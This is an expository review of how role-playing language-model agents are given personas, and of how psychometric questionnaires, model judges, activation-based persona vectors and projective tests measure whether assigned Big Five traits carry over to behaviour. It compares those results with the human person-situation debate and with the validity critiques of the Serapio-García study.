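# Persona consistency and trait transfer in role-playing language-model agents

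## Characters, traits and questionnaires

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learned to do this from the writing of many people, so it can write in the voice of almost any of them, or of an invented person. A role-playing agent is a language model prompted or trained to speak and act as a given character. The character, with its traits, values and knowledge, is the persona. The persona is distinct from the model, since the same model can answer as a pirate in one conversation and as a tax adviser in the next.

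In their survey of the field, *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) include a character's decision-making preferences among the things an agent should reproduce, along with its traits and manner of speech. That standard is demanding, and role-playing chatbots became popular before any had met it. The survey cites a May 2025 tally in which the chatbot service Character.AI had more than 25 million monthly users and over 18 million characters. Social scientists are interested in role-playing for a different reason, which is that a model that could answer questions as thousands of different people would make surveys very cheap.

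Both uses depend on trait transfer, a change that the persona causes in answers or behaviour outside its own description. Someone who writes "you are cheerful" into a prompt presumably wants a cheerful bedtime story, not just a yes to the question "are you cheerful?" Finding out whether trait transfer happens is largely a measurement problem, and most of the tools come from personality psychology.

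### Giving a model a character

The easiest method is a persona prompt, text placed before a task that tells the model who to be. According to *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), the usual intuition is that a role gives the task a context and so activates a more relevant part of what the model has learned. The paper also notes that rigorous study of persona prompting lags well behind its popularity.

An invented character might have this two-sentence prompt: "You are Nora Pell, a 52-year-old ferry captain. You are talkative, bold and full of energy." The first sentence is a short description, and the second sets traits by adjective. Those adjectives all describe an extravert, so extraversion is an assigned trait, meaning one that the prompt states explicitly. The prompt leaves open whether Nora keeps her cabin tidy or lies awake worrying, so tidiness and worry are among her unassigned traits.

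A prompt can also hold example dialogue, such as a few exchanges in which Nora teases her passengers. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for the Harry Potter character Hermione Granger that combines a description, example conversations and a list of requirements. The paper also sorts personas by their source material. A demographic persona ("You are a mathematician") draws on statistical stereotypes already in the model, a character persona on a known figure's books or films, and an individualized persona on data about one user. Nora is a demographic persona with a name, so what a model writes about her tidiness will probably depend a good deal on what people have written about ferry captains.

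Biographies are longer and more vivid, but they can assign traits that the researcher meant to leave unassigned. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses several versions of its persona prompts. The barest lists only sex, age, education and income. For a richer version, a language model playing a creative writer turns such data into a description of 120 to 150 words, which includes hobbies, a most memorable experience, a current life goal and a personality, among other details. If Nora's biography mentions that she has never sailed late, the biographer has assigned her dependability, and a high score for it is not much evidence about unassigned traits.

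Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights. Developers can train on raw text such as novels, on conversations in character, or on people's preferences between replies. Wang and colleagues describe one project, Ditto, with 4,000 characters and another, CoSER, with more than 17,700 drawn from novels. According to Chen and colleagues, training works well, but each new persona needs more of it, whereas a prompt needs no training and only takes up space in the conversation. A model with no persona prompt still has a default persona, the traits it shows when nothing in the prompt asks for others. According to one hypothesis, the persona selection model, this default is also a character that training has selected from the many a model can imitate.

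### Scoring a personality

English has thousands of words for what people are like. Ratings on those words tend to move together, so that people who are anxious are often also fearful, and organised people are often hardworking. As *Personality Genomics* recounts, psychologists in the mid-twentieth century used these correlations to boil the list down, and the result was the Big Five. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, who gave thirteen psychological scales to five language models, define the five traits roughly as follows:

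- Openness is willingness to try new things, with creativity and a taste for art and unusual ideas.
- Conscientiousness is being organised, responsible and dependable.
- Extraversion is being outgoing and drawing energy from company.
- Agreeableness is compassion and cooperativeness.
- Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, anger and depression.

An inventory measures traits by self-report. The respondent rates statements about itself on a numbered scale, typically from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for a trait is the average over its items. Huang and colleagues used a 44-item inventory with eight items on extraversion. The newer BFI-2, which *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* used with human participants, has 60 items, twelve for each trait. A short version in *Personality Traits and Further Training* measures extraversion with only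 two items, "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved".

Agreeing with "is reserved" lowers the extraversion score, so the item is reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the rating from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 3 stays a 3. Here are those two items and two more added for illustration, answered first as Nora might and then as a model would if it strongly agreed with everything.

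| Item | Key | Nora's rating | Nora, scored | Agrees with all | Agrees with all, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is outgoing, sociable | forward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| is talkative | forward | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| is reserved | reversed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| tends to be quiet | reversed | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The indiscriminate agreer scores 3, the midpoint. So does anyone who gives the same answer *a* to every item, since (2*a* + 2(6 − *a*))/4 is 3 whatever *a* is. A score of 3 can therefore mean a moderately sociable character, a model that answered "neutral" four times, or a model that claimed to be both the life of the party and a recluse. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which models endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". The average before reversal reveals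 this kind of agreement. Nora's is 3, as it should be for a consistent respondent on a balanced scale, while the agreer's is 5.

Balance matters here. With three forward items and one reversed, blanket agreement would score 4 and pass for real sociability.

### What a score is worth

A score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when it should. Psychologists check this by repeating the test later (test-retest reliability), by asking in equivalent wording (parallel forms), and by seeing whether answers to items for the same trait correlate (internal consistency). Internal consistency is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. Alpha was 0.66 for the two extraversion items above and only 0.35 for the three agreeableness items beside them. Low values like these are a drawback of very short questionnaires. For established human instruments, Lin gives 0.70 to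 0.90 as common benchmarks.

The correlation between a measure and an outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the true correlation is perfect.

Language models complicate these checks. At temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose its likeliest next word, a repeated question gets nearly the same answer every time, so near-perfect test-retest reliability is almost worthless as evidence. Parallel forms are a harder test. Lin cites studies in which personality profiles changed when the answer options had letters instead of numbers, or ran in reverse order. Treating a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand respondents also makes the margins of error look far too small.

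A test can be reliable without being valid, just as a thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives the same reading every time. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the trait it is named for, and psychologists argue for it by gathering several kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that the score correlates with other signs of the same trait. For example, Nora's extraversion score should rise and fall with her score on a second extraversion questionnaire. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't track traits it should be unrelated to. If every adjective that raises Nora's extraversion score raises her agreeableness and conscientiousness scores by as much, the questionnaire may be measuring something like general niceness. A likely cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

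Lin raises a more basic objection. A test can be valid only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and causes the score, and nobody has established that a language model has anything like anxiety to measure. The standard inventories may also have appeared word for word in the training data. The objection is weaker for role-playing agents because the experimenter writes the persona. A comparison between two versions of Nora can therefore show that the wording caused a difference in the answers, even if it is unclear what attribute the answers reflect. But it cannot show that an agent that answers like an extravert will behave like one.

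Researchers often use a second language model to judge the traits in an agent's writing, because there is usually too much text for people to read. They give the judge the text, a definition of the trait and a scale, then average its ratings over many texts. The main weakness is that the judge and the agent are both language models trained on much the same material. A high rating for extraversion may therefore reflect a shared stereotype, such as the use of exclamation marks, that a human reader would not take for personality. Researchers need to check the judge's ratings against human ratings before relying on them.

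*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a model judge's ratings with human ratings of models' ordinary behaviour, not of assigned characters. The two correlated at 0.51 on average, so they shared about a quarter of their variance. Noise in the human ratings must explain part of the shortfall, because even the most reliable human scale had a reliability of 0.62, which limits its possible correlation to about 0.79. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. On guardedness, the judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, while the self-reports had a slight negative correlation. A model judge therefore looks usable but rough, and preferable to relying on the agent's self-reports.

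### How far a trait can travel

Experiments on trait transfer differ in how closely the test matches the persona description. In the closest match, the model only has to restate an assigned trait. For example, Nora's prompt calls her talkative and bold, and the model rates the inventory item "is outgoing, sociable" 5. This is hardly more than paraphrase, so passing shows that the model can follow an instruction. If a model fails, there is no reason to test it further.

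The questionnaire items "tends to be lazy" and "gets nervous easily" cover traits that Nora's two-sentence description does not assign. The model's answers must therefore come from the stereotype of a captain, the traits that usually appear alongside boldness in ordinary prose, or the model's default persona. Spillover is trait transfer to a characteristic that the description does not mention. To detect it, an experimenter could change the adjectives to "quiet, timid and easily tired", keep the ferry detail the same, and check whether the conscientiousness score changes. There is no right answer to how conscientious Nora is, because spillover can be scored as correct or mistaken only when the persona copies a real person or a character with a settled reputation.

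An experimenter can also test a trait without a questionnaire by having the character write other kinds of text. Nora drafts a notice about a cancelled sailing, or a short story about a beekeeper, and a judge who has not seen the prompt rates the author's extraversion. If Nora writes in the first line that she has always been a bold woman, the judge is in effect reading the persona description.

Traits can also be tested through choices. Nora might divide money with a stranger, or play a card game in which each card turned over brings a small gain or, occasionally, a heavy loss. If she is bold, she should turn over more cards. However, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported traits, though stable, did not consistently predict their behavior in such tasks. It also helps to decide beforehand what behavior a trait predicts. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience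 experiments, in which an authority orders the participant to give a learner electric shocks, Lin reports that models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt. This result makes sense if agreeableness means sparing the learner, but is surprising if it means going along with the experimenter.

The last form of consistency is across conversations, prompts and models. If the completed questionnaire is still in view when Nora plays cards, the model can produce bold play simply by continuing in line with its earlier answers. Experimenters can rule this out by running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so that the model can't see either one during the other. They can then reword Nora's description, and finally give the same character to a different company's model.

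The order follows distance from the description's wording, and an agent can succeed at a later step without succeeding at the earlier ones. Lin cites a model that scored low on extraversion in an inventory and then wrote highly extraverted answers to open-ended scenarios.

### The human benchmark

People do not behave very consistently across situations either. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits to describe it. Correlations between a personality score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceeded 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Mischel's side, who became known as situationists, cited experiments suggesting that situations influence behaviour strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia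 of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes one in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

One reply was that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* equates it with making correct predictions about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In 1983, Funder and Ozer converted the results of classic demonstrations of situational power to the same scale and also got about 0.40. A later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology at 0.21.

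Traits usually correlate with single, specific behaviours at levels below Mischel's ceiling. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, write that correlations between broad traits and particular behaviours in people rarely exceed about 0.20, which is 4% of the variation. That figure seems fair, perhaps even a little high. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* summarises a search through 200 everyday behaviours in which the ten most closely tied to each trait had average correlations with it ranging from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. Because those ten were the strongest of 200, a behaviour that a researcher picks in advance should correlate less.

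*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) gave the more important reply, drawing on studies in which people recorded several times a day how extraverted, agreeable and so on they were being at that moment. A typical person varied more from occasion to occasion than people differed from one another. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another week.

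A simple calculation reconciles the two findings. Let ρ be the share of variation in momentary behaviour that reflects stable differences between people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.20 to 0.40 for ρ. In the simplest model, a person's behaviour at two single moments correlates at ρ, while two averages of *k* moments each correlate at *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.20 and each average covers five reports a day for a week, *k* is 35 and the two averages correlate at 0.90.

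The same reasoning applies to a questionnaire that correlates at only 0.20 with any single act. Its correlation with the average of *k* acts is 0.20 × √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)), or 0.42 for the same week. Correlations in real data are similar. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* cites values of 0.18 to 0.56 between trait questionnaires and averaged daily manifestations.

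Fleeson concluded that the situationists were right about behaviour at a given moment and the trait psychologists were right about trends over time. Few psychologists now hold the strong situationist view, and a later synthesis, Whole Trait Theory, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. Some disagreement remains about how much consistency a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 implies. Fleeson thinks that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar, whereas according to the W. W. Norton textbook, the most talkative guest at a party will probably also talk most in the queue at a government office. With correlations of this size, Fleeson is right that the most talkative guest will probably not be the most talkative person elsewhere. The textbook is right in a weaker sense, because a guest in the more talkative half of the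 party will probably be in the more talkative half elsewhere too.

A correlation of about 0.2 between a role-playing agent's broad trait and a single decision would match the correlation found in humans. More specific questions should predict decisions better. Kocielnik and colleagues put the human correlation at about 0.47 when the questionnaire asks what a person intends to do in the task that follows, rather than what the person is like in general.

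The comparison needs some care because experimenters can write one prompt for the boldest person imaginable and another for the most timid, and correlations across such extremes are higher than across ordinary people. Averaging a hundred runs of the same card game also differs from averaging a person's behaviour over weeks, as Fleeson did. It removes the randomness in the model's choice of words but keeps whatever is peculiar to that game, whereas a person's week includes different situations, such as seminars and parties. Greater consistency does not always make a model more humanlike, either. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* points out that research on personas tends to assume a ρ of about 1, meaning a profile that never varies with circumstances. If Nora were equally boisterous at a funeral and on the car deck, she would have a very stable trait but would not resemble a real person.

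## Setting traits by adjective and testing whether the scores are valid

A role-playing agent assigned a trait should at least be able to report it on a questionnaire. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) studied this step in detail in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team examined whether a language model's scores on a personality test are meaningful, and whether a prompt can set a trait to a chosen level. Their 18 models, from Google's PaLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o, are from 2022 to 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but researchers still use and debate the method.

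### Nine levels of a trait

The method starts from the lexical hypothesis, which holds that ordinary language comes to have words for the personality differences people care about. Serapio-García and colleagues took the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives, arranged in opposed pairs such as "silent" and "talkative", and extended it to 104 so that each of the 30 narrower facets scored by their main questionnaire (such as gregariousness, orderliness and anxiety) had at least one pair.

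Qualifiers then turn each pair into a nine-level scale. A character can be extremely timid, very timid, timid, a bit timid, neither timid nor bold, a bit bold, bold, very bold or extremely bold. Every adjective for the trait gets the same qualifier. Level 7 for extraversion is "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous", which is roughly Nora Pell's prompt with a few extra adjectives. At level 4 she would be a bit silent, a bit timid and so on. *SAC* (2025) later applied graded intensity to sixteen traits instead of five.

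### One model, 1,250 respondents

Before setting any traits, the researchers tested whether the scores were valid. Calculating correlations requires respondents who differ, and a model with no persona prompt is only one respondent. The researchers therefore varied the text around each questionnaire item, using 50 short biographies from a dialogue dataset (a typical line is "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) counted as a respondent. The prompts contained no trait adjectives at this stage.

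Every respondent took two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, along with 11 short scales for related things such as mood and aggression. These had 419 items in all, and each model gave 523,750 answers across all respondents. The researchers put each item in a fresh prompt so that the model's earlier answers could not influence later ones. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, such as "1" to "5", and took the most likely one as its answer instead of having it write one out.

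For reliability they computed Cronbach's alpha and two related indices, and required at least 0.70 on all three. For a scale of *k* items,

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so alpha is 0. If they all rise and fall together by the same amount, alpha is 1. If they tend to move in opposite directions, alpha is negative.

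The researchers measured convergent validity as the correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait, which had to be at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, this correlation had to exceed those between different traits, such as extraversion on one inventory and agreeableness on the other, by an average of at least 0.40. They tested criterion validity with the 11 extra scales. In people, for example, agreeableness is associated with low aggression, and a model's scores should show a similarly strong association.

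In the results below, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. A base model has been trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Type | Same trait, two inventories | Different traits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
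| Mistral 7B Instruct | tuned | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | tuned | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | tuned | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | tuned | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tuned | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | tuned | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning mattered most. Every base model failed, including Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters, whereas Flan-PaLM passed the convergent test at 8 billion. Among tuned models, Flan-PaLM 8B was uneven, with a correlation above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness, and the larger versions were better and more even. Reliability followed the same pattern, and GPT-4o's alphas on the IPIP-NEO ranged from 0.95 to 0.97. On the external scales, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security.

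In the column for different traits, the correlations averaged 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-3.5, although the Big Five are only weakly correlated in people. Something general was moving all five scores together, perhaps how pleasant the biography made the person seem.

### What the adjectives did

The shaping experiment combined five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies into 2,250 prompts, and the model answered the whole IPIP-NEO after each one. For eleven of the twelve models tested, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged at least 0.80. Rank correlation measures whether scores rise in the right order but not by how much, so the researchers also measured the distance between the median scores at levels 1 and 9, which could be at most 4 points. The distance was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B but only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, whose "extremely" introverted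 and "extremely" extraverted characters therefore did not score far apart.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also pushed the other four traits to extremes. Flan-PaLM 540B's and GPT-4o's scores still shifted by an average of at least 2.5 points.

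A rank correlation of 0.80 is weaker evidence that the model has adopted a persona than it seems, because the prompts and the questionnaires use similar wording. One BFI item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the level 7 prompt contains the word "talkative". The shaping experiment used the IPIP-NEO, where the match is usually less literal but still close. For example, a prompt that sets high agreeableness includes the word "cooperative", and an item on the questionnaire is about whether the character values cooperation over competition. The wording is close partly because the researchers matched their adjectives to the facets that the IPIP-NEO scores. A model could therefore score well by matching synonyms, whether or not it would go on to act cooperatively.

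So the result shows that the larger models can restate a graded description in a different format. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks of agents with assigned personalities, uses its questionnaire only to check that the prompt has worked.

### From ratings to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues had so far validated questionnaires against other questionnaires, so they gave the same 2,250 prompts to the largest model in each of four families and had it write social media updates. Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text, scored the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with post scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier work on people. The trait level requested in the prompt also predicted post scores well, with average correlations from 0.68 to 0.82 depending on the model. The lowest correlation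 was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM 540B's openness.

This is better evidence, because a status update needn't repeat the description. But the prompts ran from one extreme to the other, which raises the correlation and makes the comparison with people less impressive. If the spread of traits grows by a factor *u* and the rest of the relationship stays the same, a correlation *r* becomes *ur*/√(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). A factor of 2.2 would turn 0.38 into 0.67. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap this accounts for, but it is probably a fair amount.

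The same adjectives were in the prompt when the model filled in the test and when it wrote the posts, so the scores and posts would correlate even if both simply echoed the prompt. The questionnaire is useful as a predictor only if it detects differences between characters that aren't already obvious from the prompt. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. But in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores on other tests, which covered sexism, racism and morality, did not match their behaviour in related tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

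### Agreeing with both sides

A more basic dispute is whether a test built for people measures the same thing in a model. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and a test has it if respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. In symbols, *F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*), where *x* is the set of answers, *w* the trait level and *v* the group. A real ferry captain and a model playing Nora, if equally extraverted, should be equally likely to agree that they are talkative. If the model tends to answer "agree" whatever the statement, the equality fails, and the same score no longer indicates the same level of extraversion in both.

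In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023; conference version 2025), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without personas, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. They reversed the scores on the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted each respondent's average on those items from the average on the forward-keyed ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 got 1.5, far outside the normal human range. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not significantly different from them.

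Their other experiment used the 60-item BFI-2 and personas made of a few lines such as "I love to hike". They applied principal component analysis, which finds a small number of dimensions that explain how answers vary together. Human answers produce five dimensions, each tied to the items for one trait, with reverse-keyed items pointing the opposite way. None of the three models produced that pattern. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward and reversed items, and the other two showed less.

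Serapio-García and colleagues did not rely on factor analysis because it assumes something closer to a random sample, and their respondents were not independent, since they reused the same biographies many times. They still ran one, with warnings, and found that over 72% of items loaded on the expected trait in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with under 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral Instruct. Sühr and colleagues' test also has weaknesses. They had 100 completed questionnaires per setting for 60 items, which is few for this method, and details such as a fondness for hiking may give a model too little information about a character's neuroticism for any structure to appear.

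Newer and larger studies have mostly strengthened the critics' case. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models an inventory they had adapted for language models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the same 300-item inventory as Serapio-García and colleagues, with 56 tuned models and 20,993 people. If a respondent has a trait level θ and a lean *b* towards the high end of a 1-to-5 scale, their average rating before any reversal is θ + *b* on forward items and 6 − θ + *b* on reversed ones. A higher θ raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher *b* raises both. The correlation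 ρ between the two averages across respondents is therefore negative if the trait accounts for more of the variance and positive if the lean does. The lean's share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2.

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the lean accounted for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 9 to 16% among people and 81 to 90% among models. (Sühr and colleagues' index is 2*b*, so the two papers measure the same tendency.) Some models leaned towards the low end, so a tendency to agree can't fully explain the lean.

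The pattern also affected reliability. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with how consistent the models seemed. Scales with few or no reversed items had alphas between 0.85 and 0.96, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales.

The open models' lean shrank slightly, but not significantly, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, did better. Their typical lean matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double it on openness and extraversion. This partly supports the reply that more capable models answer more stably. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also finds coherent and fairly stable profiles, but notes that they may reflect common patterns of language and does not settle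 whether they are valid.

This may apply less to role-playing agents, because Meyer and colleagues tested only default personas. When models closely resemble each other, their traits vary little, so the lean accounts for a large share of the variation in their scores. An experimenter who moves Nora from extremely timid to extremely bold creates plenty of trait variation. The IPIP-NEO is also nearly balanced, so a lean towards "agree" would have lowered Serapio-García and colleagues' alphas, as it may have done for the base PaLM model, whose alphas went as low as −0.55. GPT-4o's alphas of 0.95 or more must therefore come largely from the content of the items.

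The merging of traits is a more serious problem because balanced items don't guard against it. Without measurement invariance, Nora's score also can't be compared with people's scores. A researcher can still say that one version of Nora scored higher than another, but not that she is more outgoing than 80% of ferry captains.

### The same question in other words

In *Self-Assessment Tests Are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, first posted in 2023, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models the same test under three prompts with the same meaning, then changed the order of the answer options. Both changes produced substantially different scores, according to the summary in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026). Those models are now old, but the problem has persisted. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma,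 Zhang and Weng (2026) reworded the items of two inventories ten times without changing their meaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, the neuroticism score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, had a standard deviation across the rewordings of 18.1 points on a 50-item inventory and 9.0 on a 120-item one. Agreeableness varied less, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2.

Serapio-García and colleagues deliberately varied the wording and still got high reliability, but sensitivity to wording can itself raise measured reliability in their design. Each of their 1,250 respondents kept the same wording throughout both inventories. If one way of introducing the items raises a model's extraversion scores, it does so across items and on both tests, which increases alpha and the correlation between the tests. A cleaner check would be to give each character the test in many wordings and compare the variation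 within characters with the variation between them.

For role-playing, the size of an effect has to be compared with the variation in the scores. Ma and colleagues' 18 points would correspond to about 0.7 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Flan-PaLM 540B's shift of 3.67 points between extreme characters would still be clear despite that much variation, but the difference between a bold Nora and a very bold one might not be.

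### Looking good on a test

Social desirability bias is a familiar problem when people take personality tests for a job. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys*, found a similar bias in models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They varied how many Big Five questions a model saw at once, since more questions make it clearer that they belong to a personality test. As the number grew, the answers moved towards higher extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower neuroticism. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, which are very large effects. Reordering or paraphrasing the questions made little difference. Reversing all the items weakened the bias but didn't remove it, so a tendency to agree with statements doesn't fully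 explain it.

Giving items one at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, should reduce the effect, but it can't remove whatever training has already put into the default persona. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions and concluded that alignment training shifts scores towards desirable traits. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes the same change over time, with early models such as GPT-3 often scoring high on dark traits and modern ones scoring high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. This may also explain why four traits merged, since a single tendency to sound nice would raise or lower them together.

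A persona prompt changes the situation, because a villain who claims to be kind is out of character. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents playing 15 anime characters and 15 simulated counselling clients. Each agent answered questionnaires under neutral conditions, then in a job interview that invited it to show its best self, then in a confidential counselling session that asked for honesty. The Big Five answers hardly changed. Chance-corrected agreement with the neutral answers was 0.84 and 0.85, and about 60% of the changes went in the same direction, where 50% would mean no bias.

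On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% of the changes in the job interview were in the healthier direction. In the counselling session, 88% were, although people usually disclose more distress when they believe they are speaking in confidence. The bias towards making a good impression thus seems mild for ordinary traits in character and strong for subjects that developers train models to handle carefully.

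### Measuring traits without a questionnaire

If self-report is the trouble, one remedy is to interview the character and another is to look inside the model. Ma and colleagues take the second route with activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They prompt a model to show a trait strongly, to avoid it, and to behave neutrally, then average the activations in each condition. The difference between the strong and avoiding averages is a direction in the space of activations, called a persona vector. Let **p** be that vector and **n** the difference between the neutral and avoiding averages. The model's neutral position along the line is

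*c* = (**n** · **p**)/(**p** · **p**),

limited to values from 0 to 1. A second language model rates the trait in the text written in the two extreme conditions, and the final score lies a fraction *c* of the way between those ratings. If the avoiding text scored 10, the strong text scored 90 and *c* was 0.4, the model would score 42.

This method gives more stable scores. When Ma and colleagues varied the questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points with this method, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 on the two questionnaires and 15.3 when a judge rated open-ended answers. The method was the most stable for every trait and model they tried, although the judge's ratings were almost as stable for agreeableness (0.69, against 0.68 for the method).

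A stable score may still be wrong. The four methods gave average extraversion scores of 42.9, 47.5, 66.7 and 58.8, in the same order, and the experiment doesn't show which is correct. Ma and colleagues claim that their method lowers variance, but not that it gets the absolute level right. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models, and the team tested it on only three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The same projection could presumably place Nora somewhere between the extremes, but they used it only on the models' neutral behaviour.

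Wang and colleagues' *GenPT* revives the projective test, in which a person describes an ambiguous picture and a psychologist interprets the description. It uses unfinished sentences such as "I feel that my father is always ...", along with inkblots and scenes that are newly made so they cannot have been in the model's training data. None of these items states what it measures. One language model plays the character, a second scores its responses using clinical schemes, and a third call turns those scores into trait levels.

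The method avoided the questionnaires' consistent drift on suicidal thoughts, but its results were considerably less stable. Agreement between the neutral and reframed Big Five results fell to between 0.23 and 0.63, depending on the interpreting model. The questionnaire was also slightly more accurate on the anime characters' Big Five levels in an online personality database, getting 37% exactly right compared with 24% to 33% for *GenPT*. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the questionnaire items and the persona text, which also makes high scores after an adjective prompt weak evidence. With 15 characters and five traits, though, the gap between 37% and 33% is only three ratings out of 75.

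For depression the order reversed. *GenPT* placed three to six of the 15 simulated clients (20% to 40%) at the correct level out of four, while the questionnaire placed two (13%). Random guessing would place about four correctly.

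## Interviewing fictional characters

Unlike Nora Pell, Hermione Granger has been read about by millions of people, who broadly agree on what she is like. In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023; conference version 2024) used this kind of agreement to assess role-playing agents. They built agents for 32 well-known characters, gave them personality tests, and compared the results with fans' opinions. They also tried replacing the rating scale with an interview.

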